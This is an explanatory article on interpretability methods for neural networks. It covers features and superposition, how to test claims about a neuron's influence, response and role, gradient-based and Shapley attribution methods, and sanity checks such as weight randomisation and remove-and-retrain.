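# Interpretability techniques for neural networks: how to explain what internal components compute, and how to test the explanation

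## What there is to explain inside a network, and what counts as an explanation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. The people who build a network therefore know how it was trained and can print every weight, but they still cannot say how it tells a dog from a fox. Interpretability researchers try to explain how networks do such things by finding out which parts of an input mattered, what the internal parts of a network respond to, and which of those parts cause a given output.

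*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to explain what the parts of a network do. A researcher can take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it, or start from a human concept such as "dog" and search the network for a part that matches. Both methods produce a claim about what a part does, and most of the difficulty lies in showing that the claim is true.

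### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A layer is a set of neurons that compute in parallel, and the list of their activations is the input to the next layer. This list defines an arrow in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a particular mixture of neurons. A component is any internal part that one might want to explain, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction.

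In an image network, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels. Most such networks are convolutional, meaning that a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. Early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns. *Zoom In*, an essay that set out to trace image networks neuron by neuron, describes a dog's head assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. The last layer gives one score, or logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component affects the choice of "dog" only if it changes the "dog" logit relative to the others.

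Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back, first through its attention heads and then through a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

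$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their part.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. In "The dog chased its", a head might carry information from "dog" to the position of "its", where the network has to score the next token. The MLP works on each position separately. At the end, the network computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a vector stored for that token.

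Since the stream is a sum, we can split a logit into a contribution from each component. The split ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as a single factor for any given input. The split also covers only what each component added directly. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the "tail" logit but still supply the information that a later MLP needs.

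### Why the weights do not give the answer

In the first layer of an image network, weights correspond to pixels, so displaying a neuron's weights as a small picture often reveals an edge. In later layers, weights apply to the outputs of other neurons. A weight of 0.8 means little without knowing what the neuron it applies to responds to, which depends on the neurons before it. The ReLU makes the weights harder to interpret because it cuts off part of the sum on some inputs and not on others. The neuron's effect on the network's output also depends on the weights of every later component that receives its output.

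Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the individual coordinates of vectors such as those in the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Applying a random invertible transformation to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, changes every number in the vectors but leaves the network's behavior exactly the same. They say such a space has a non-privileged basis. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes. This makes training more likely to align meanings with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

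It can also be hard to know what to look for, because a network may solve a task in a way people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues list image models that recognised elephants by their hide more than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) solved it with a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and they would have found nothing if they had searched its weights for the carrying of digits.

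### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

If weights and single coordinates are the wrong units, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the network's behaviour. Much work also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The hypothesis is accurate enough for many concepts to be useful, but it has known counterexamples.

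A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reproduces an example from earlier work, a neuron in an image network that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. "Unrelated" is a human judgement, and the things a neuron responds to may seem unrelated only because people have no word for the property they share.

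Superposition is a proposed explanation in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Overlap causes interference, since an active feature also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out much of the interference. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, but warned that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, which requires that every feature's direction overlap with at least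 one other's and that a single decoder can recover all the features to within a stated error.

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out, but a layer with enough neurons for its features can have them too. Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents only "dog" and "car", along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that training can produce such mixtures incidentally, even when there are ample neurons for all the features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) suggests that this happens because a network has many more overlapping encodings available than separate ones. Some neurons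 may also only appear to be polysemantic. A neuron active for both river banks and savings banks may simply respond to the word "bank", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures mistake many such neurons for evidence of superposition. Researchers have disputed since 2026 whether most neurons have several meanings at all.

The right method depends on the cause. Rotating the axes completely fixes the 45-degree case, but no rotation can separate more features than there are axes. Separating that many features requires a larger set of directions and a way to find them.

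### Three claims about a "dog" neuron

Suppose an image classifier gives "dog" its highest logit for a photograph of a terrier on a lawn, and a neuron in a late layer is strongly active. A researcher might say that the terrier's snout affected the output, that the neuron responds to dogs, or that the neuron raises the "dog" score. The first claim is about influence, the second about response and the third about role, and people easily confuse them.

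The influence claim concerns one photograph and need not mention the neuron. We can test it by covering the snout and checking whether the "dog" logit falls by more than it does when a patch of the same size covers another part of the photograph. If the logit hardly moves, the claim that the network needed the snout is wrong. The weaker claim that the snout contributed may still be true, because the ears and tail might have been enough once the snout was covered. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that heat maps assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they do not do here. The test can also mislead if a grey square on a dog's face resembles nothing in the training data.

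Testing the response claim requires many photographs, including near misses such as wolves, foxes, cats, empty lawns and leads without dogs. The test measures how often a dog is present when the neuron fires, and how often the neuron fires when a dog is present. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, and the neuron fires strongly on 100 photographs, all of dogs. It does not fire strongly on the other 400 dog photographs, so it may respond to something narrower, such as spaniels, even though its most activating images all show dogs. Strong firing on car bonnets would also count against the claim. Firing on empty lawns would suggest that the neuron responds to grass, which is under most of the dogs.

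None of this tests the neuron's role, because a neuron can track dogs perfectly while every later component ignores it. Supporting a claim about its role requires an intervention. On dog photographs, researchers can fix the activation at its average value and check whether the "dog" logit drops relative to the others. They can then raise the activation on a cat photograph and check whether the "dog" logit rises. The change should be larger than the same treatment produces in other, equally active neurons. If it isn't, or if all the logits fall together, the claim fails as stated. A null result still needs careful interpretation, since later components sometimes compensate for a missing part. A positive result also has limits. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request without necessarily being the only place where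 the model represents refusal.

The role claim can be true when the response claim is false. For example, in a network trained on pets in gardens, a neuron that responds to lawns rather than dogs would probably raise the "dog" score.

Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can predict a feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that were not used to develop it, and few published explanations reach this level.

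### Plausible, faithful, and without an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible when it convinces people, and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A heat map that highlights the terrier's face, for example, would look convincing even if the network had based its decision on the lawn. Comparing the heat map with a person's outline of the dog does not test faithfulness either, because the outline shows what the network should have used.

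An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think no explanation can be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. The practical aim is to say how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

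Explanations of a neuron would be easier to check if there were a known correct answer to compare them with. The classifier's training data include a label for each photograph, but no record of what the neuron is for. The weights determine its behaviour exactly, but in a form that nobody can use as an explanation. There is also no complete list of possible answers, because a network may represent things that people have no name for.

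Researchers therefore use indirect checks. They can build a small network whose workings they know in advance, though it may differ from networks that learned from data. They can also run a method where there should be nothing to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and cites methods whose output stays the same when researchers replace the model's weights with random ones. Such output can't explain what the model learned, because it doesn't depend on the learned weights.

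The main families of method differ in which claim they can support and in how much access to the network they require.

| Method family | Claim it can support | Access it needs | Best-known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | What the network does, with no claim about its parts | Inputs and outputs | Cannot separate two mechanisms that give the same outputs |
| Attribution and saliency maps | Influence: this input mattered | Outputs; for many methods, gradients | Some maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones |
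| Feature visualisation and top examples | Response, at the strongest activations | Activations; gradients to synthesise images | Leaves out weaker activations, where the meaning may differ |
| Descriptions of neurons in words | Response | Activations and a model to write the text | A description can fit the top examples and fail elsewhere |
| Probes | A layer holds information about X | Activations and labelled examples | Finds information that the network never uses |
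| Lenses and trained readers | What an intermediate vector encodes | Activations, and output weights or a trained reader | The reader may supply content of its own |
| Sparse autoencoders | Response, for learned directions | Very many activations and a training run | Directions kept near their random start score close to trained ones, as Shi and colleagues report |
| Ablation and activation patching | Role: this component does Y | Power to overwrite activations | Other components compensate, or the altered activations are unnatural |
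| Circuit discovery | Role, for a set of connected components | Power to overwrite activations, over many runs | May capture only part of the computation |

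## Scoring which inputs mattered: attribution methods

An attribution method takes one input and one number that the network computes from it, such as the "dog" logit for the terrier photograph, and gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to that number. The parts may be pixels, image patches or word tokens. Occlusion, a simple attribution method, covers part of the image, such as the terrier's snout, and measures how much the logit falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied occlusion across whole images to find the regions that mattered for classification.

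A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Occlusion takes one forward pass for the original photograph and one for each covered patch, so a seven-by-seven grid of patches takes 50. A backward pass uses the chain rule to work from the output back to the input, and it computes the slope of the output with respect to every pixel at once. Most attribution methods use a backward pass because it takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, regardless of the number of pixels.

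### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their saliency map is the size of the gradient at each pixel:

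$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score and $x_i$ is one pixel. For a colour image, each pixel's value in the map is the largest value over the three colour channels. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot, not that the pixel made the class score high.

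Multiplying by the input comes closer to a contribution:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient × input is exactly the term that the input adds to the sum. In a deep network, the slope can change between zero and $x$, but the score uses only the slope at $x$. An input of zero always scores zero, even if the network relies on it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart rate of zero, which should matter a great deal to a model that predicts heart conditions.

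### When the slope is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what goes wrong with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient and the gradient times the input both give the only input a score of 0. But $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$, so moving the input from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. The zero score violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if an input differs from a baseline (a reference input) in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

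Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to input $i$ at the point $(1 - t)x' + tx$, a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. With a baseline of 0 and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. This equals $f(2) - f(0)$ because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

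A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points. In this example, five evenly spaced points ending at the input give 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is off.

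### Importance compared with what?

If $x$ stays at 2 and the baseline moves to 1, the line covers only the flat part, so the score is 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the score is 0.5. All these scores are correct, because $f(2)$ exceeds $f(0)$ by 1, exceeds $f(0.5)$ by 0.5 and equals $f(1)$.

With several inputs, the baseline also determines how credit is divided among them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each input ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

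Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the fur of a black terrier can get no credit however much the network relies on it. An average of the training images avoids this problem for black fur but, because it is close to uniform grey, creates the same problem for a grey dog. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the broad colours, so it gives credit mainly to fine detail. Averaging the attribution scores over many baselines drawn from the training data is another option, but it takes many times as much computation. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which black and average baselines disagreed even on the sign of most attribution scores.

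A low class score is not enough to make an image a good baseline. A picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation can have an "elephant" score of zero, but attributions computed against it would partly describe the perturbation. The comparison has to be chosen first, whether it is with a black image, a blurred image, or other photographs, because a score of 0.3 for the snout has no definite meaning without it.

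### Methods that give cleaner pictures

Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging gradients over $n$ noisy copies of the input takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10–20% of the range of pixel values. If the gradients keep their signs, their average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. Averaging does little to fix saturation. In the one-ReLU example, if inputs range from 0 to 2, noise of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.4. Fewer than 1 in 100 noisy copies of $x = 2$ land where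 the function slopes, so the score is only about 0.006.

Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active on the forward pass. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the extra step, which also sets to zero any negative value arriving from the layer above:

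$$R_{\text{below}} = R_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

Here $a$ is the forward activation and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method still takes one forward and one backward pass. The maps are sharp, but they are no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, point out that the maps are also less sensitive to the chosen class than the plain gradient, so the "dog" and "cat" maps of one photograph can look similar.

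*Grad-CAM* (2016) gives up fine detail to get a map that depends on the class. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. For class $c$, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all $Z$ positions of map $A^k$, uses this average as the map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

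$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\right)$$

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer. The software enlarges the resulting small grid to the size of the photograph, so bright areas show only roughly which parts mattered. The averaging can lose information. If a feature map raises the "dog" score at the head and lowers it by as much at the feet, its weight is zero and the map is left out of the result. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this cancellation by multiplying the slope and activation at each position.

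### Methods that divide up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ splits its share $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$:

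$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns shares of the output to the units in each layer, and the shares in each layer add up to the output. It needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass. The shares become very large when the denominator used to compute them is close to zero, so most users add a small constant to it (the epsilon rule). In ReLU networks without biases, LRP with this rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

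LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

which agree for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ both give 1. In one network the final neuron receives 3 and −1 from the two inputs, so the rule gives them 1.5 and −0.5. In the other it receives 2 and −1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as unaffected by such rewriting under its standard rules, but the example breaks the basic rule above. Letting the constant −1 take a share of its own makes the two networks agree, on 3 and −1, but then the input scores no longer add up to the output.

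Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the $d$ inputs to their real values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when input $i$ switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

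Here $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The scores satisfy completeness and the method needs no gradients, but the exact calculation takes $2^d$ forward passes, which is about a million for 20 image patches and infeasible for 10,000 pixels. Sampling random orders of the inputs takes $d$ forward passes per order. KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, runs the network on random subsets of the inputs and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

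Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), starting from (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output changes only once both inputs have been switched, and either one can be switched last. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Shapley users must also decide what it means for an input to be "absent". If an ear is removed from a photograph, filling the gap with grey gives different scores from filling it with what the rest of the photograph makes likely, which is another ear.

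| Method | Passes for one map | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per patch | No |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | To $f(x)$, in linear or ReLU networks without biases |
| SmoothGrad | $n$ forward, $n$ backward | No |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | No |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | No |
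| LRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | To $f(x)$, if biases take no share |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward, often 20–300 | To $f(x) - f(x')$, with enough points |
| Shapley, exact | $2^d$ forward | To $f(x) - f(x')$, for a single baseline |
| Shapley, $M$ sampled orders | About $M \times d$ forward | To $f(x) - f(x')$, for a single baseline |

### Which output to explain

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "dog" and "cat". Sunlight in the picture adds 2 to both logits, and the snout adds 1 to the "dog" logit alone. If we score each input by its effect on the "dog" logit, sunlight gets 2 and the snout gets 1. Sunlight's score drops to 0 if we use the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, while the snout's stays at 1. Only the difference between the logits explains why the network chose "dog". Lee and colleagues build inputs like the sunlight into one of their test networks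 and penalise methods that give them credit.

Probabilities cause a different problem:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The effect of sunlight cancels here too, as it should. But the slope for the snout is 0.25 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The output flattens as the network becomes more confident, which is saturation again. Using the log-probability removes the factor $p_c$ but not the bracketed term, which also shrinks as $p_c$ approaches 1.

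At a single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank the inputs identically, since they differ only by the factor $p_c$. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points where $p_c$ differs, so its rankings for the two can differ. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a large effect. Over 120 short questions put to one language model, the rankings of prompt tokens for the probability and the log-probability correlated at only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings for the logit correlated at 0.57 with those for the log-probability and 0.62 with those for the probability.

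### What a score for a word means

A token enters a language model as a vector, so a gradient method produces one number for each coordinate. These numbers can be combined into one signed score per token by multiplying each by the matching coordinate of the token's vector and adding the products. For integrated gradients, the multiplier is the coordinate's difference from the baseline, and the sum preserves completeness. The length of the gradient vector also gives one score per token, but it has no sign.

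The usual baseline is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. But the line from zero to the vector for "dog" passes through points that match no token and that the network never trained on. Occlusion avoids such points by replacing "dog" with another token and measuring the change in, for example, the log-probability of the answer. The score then depends on the replacement, because comparing "dog" with "cat" is different from comparing it with "thing".

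A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, and each token it generates becomes an input for the next. Nguyen uses the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the answer "Le chien est noir." The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a map over all the inputs gives them much of the credit, while a map over the prompt alone highlights "black". In Nguyen's question-answering test, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The rest went to formatting tokens. Reading that map as an account of the prompt would understate the question's importance. Holding the earlier words fixed and scoring only the prompt also changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens.

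An attribution method can explain a whole answer by scoring how much each prompt word contributes to the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. Using the sum can hide the importance of a prompt word that mattered for only one answer token.

Completeness may fail in a language model. Nguyen's model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Along the line from the baseline, the choice of blocks changes abruptly, and gradients do not capture these changes. The typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 56% of that change with 20 points along the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of blocks constant cut the gap to 17% with 200 points. Even without that step, the scores ranked tokens better than chance. For 91% of the answer tokens,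 removing tokens in order of score lowered the output faster than removing them at random. On such a model, the order of the scores may be usable even though their sizes are not shares of the change in output.

Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradient-based methods miss how tokens interact, so they add second derivatives. They report better results than existing methods, though partly on a benchmark they created.

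### Where to start

For a convolutional image classifier, Grad-CAM is the best method to try first, applied to the predicted label's logit minus that of the nearest rival. The first question is usually which region mattered, the terrier or the lawn, and Grad-CAM needs only a single gradient to show this. The next step is to repeat the snout test on the bright region with the same logit difference, which takes two more forward passes, one for the bright region and one for the comparison patch. For fine detail, such as the edge of an ear, integrated gradients with at least two baselines is the better choice. For image networks without convolutional layers, occlusion is the method to start with.

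For a language model, occlusion on the prompt is a good first method. It keeps the answer fixed, replaces one prompt token at a time, and records the change in the log-probability gap between the answer token and a plausible alternative. A 200-token prompt takes 201 forward passes, which is within the range that integrated gradients needs, and occlusion requires no backward pass, zero vector or check on the sum of the scores. Each score is also easy to interpret because it measures the effect of one particular replacement. For prompts of many thousands of tokens, one can replace whole sentences first, or use the gradient times the input to pick out candidates. If the prompt states a fact twice, replacing either mention alone may change nothing, so concluding that the model didn't use the fact requires replacing both together.

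## How attribution maps mislead, and the tests that show it

An attribution map that highlights a terrier's snout may show what the network used, or it may only trace outlines visible in the photograph. Researchers can't tell which by looking at the map, because they don't know beforehand which pixels the network used. They therefore check whether the map changes when they alter something that should affect it, such as the network's weights, or something that shouldn't, such as the scale for recording brightness.

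### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A map that explains what a network learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) using Inception v3, a classifier trained on over a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step.

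The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even when no trained weights were left. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also barely changed.

The outline of a bird stayed visible in the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer. With random weights, both methods still give black pixels a score of zero if the baseline is black, while bright pixels can get large scores of random sign.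 A heat map that shows only the size of the scores will therefore look like the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so they had not learned what distinguishes one digit from another. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produces pictures that look very similar to some of these maps.

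Nie, Zhang and Patel explain why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They analyse a small convolutional network with random weights. For a patch $y$ of the image, the method produces, up to a scaling factor,

$$s(y) = \sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $v_i$ is the weight from that filter's output at this patch to the class logit. A random filter is active on a patch only if it resembles the patch at least slightly. When many such filters are added with positive weights, the resemblance accumulates and the rest cancels out. The sum is approximately the patch itself, whichever class the map is for. The plain gradient uses $v_i$ instead of $\max(v_i, 0)$. Since $v_i$ is negative as often as positive, the resemblance cancels out too, leaving noise.

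About a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 colour pixels, are enough to recover a patch to within an error of 0.1. Trained filters point in fewer directions than random ones, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers only part of the image in a trained network.

### Two replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounds the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it, but a random network's map may highlight it too. In that case, we can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are.

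They designed tasks in which a correct map for a trained network would look different from one for a random network. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, which included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on the trained network and both halves on a random one. The plain gradient gave the same results, so both methods passed.

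This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. But on ordinary photographs of a single object, where people often use it, a trained network and a random one can give nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three on the randomization test.

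Part of the reason is that gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which inflates their scores. The usual similarity measure depends on how much two maps vary together, and two maps of unrelated noise do not vary together at all. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random number for every pixel would therefore get an excellent score.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. Suppose a layer has two groups with an equal number of activations, and every activation in the strong group is at least three times as large as any in the weak group. If random weights connect both groups to a neuron in the next layer and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's will exceed it at most about 10% of the time. The regions that were most active before randomisation will therefore usually still dominate the map, as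 they should if the map is faithful. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its new logits correlated strongly with the original ones, so its explanation should have stayed similar too.

They recommend using the test only as pass or fail. Among methods that pass, a bigger change is not evidence of a better method.

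### Deleting the important pixels and training again

The blurring test can also mislead, because the network never saw partly blurred photographs during training. Its output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76.68% of intact photographs, but on only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network could not use it.

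Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better map.

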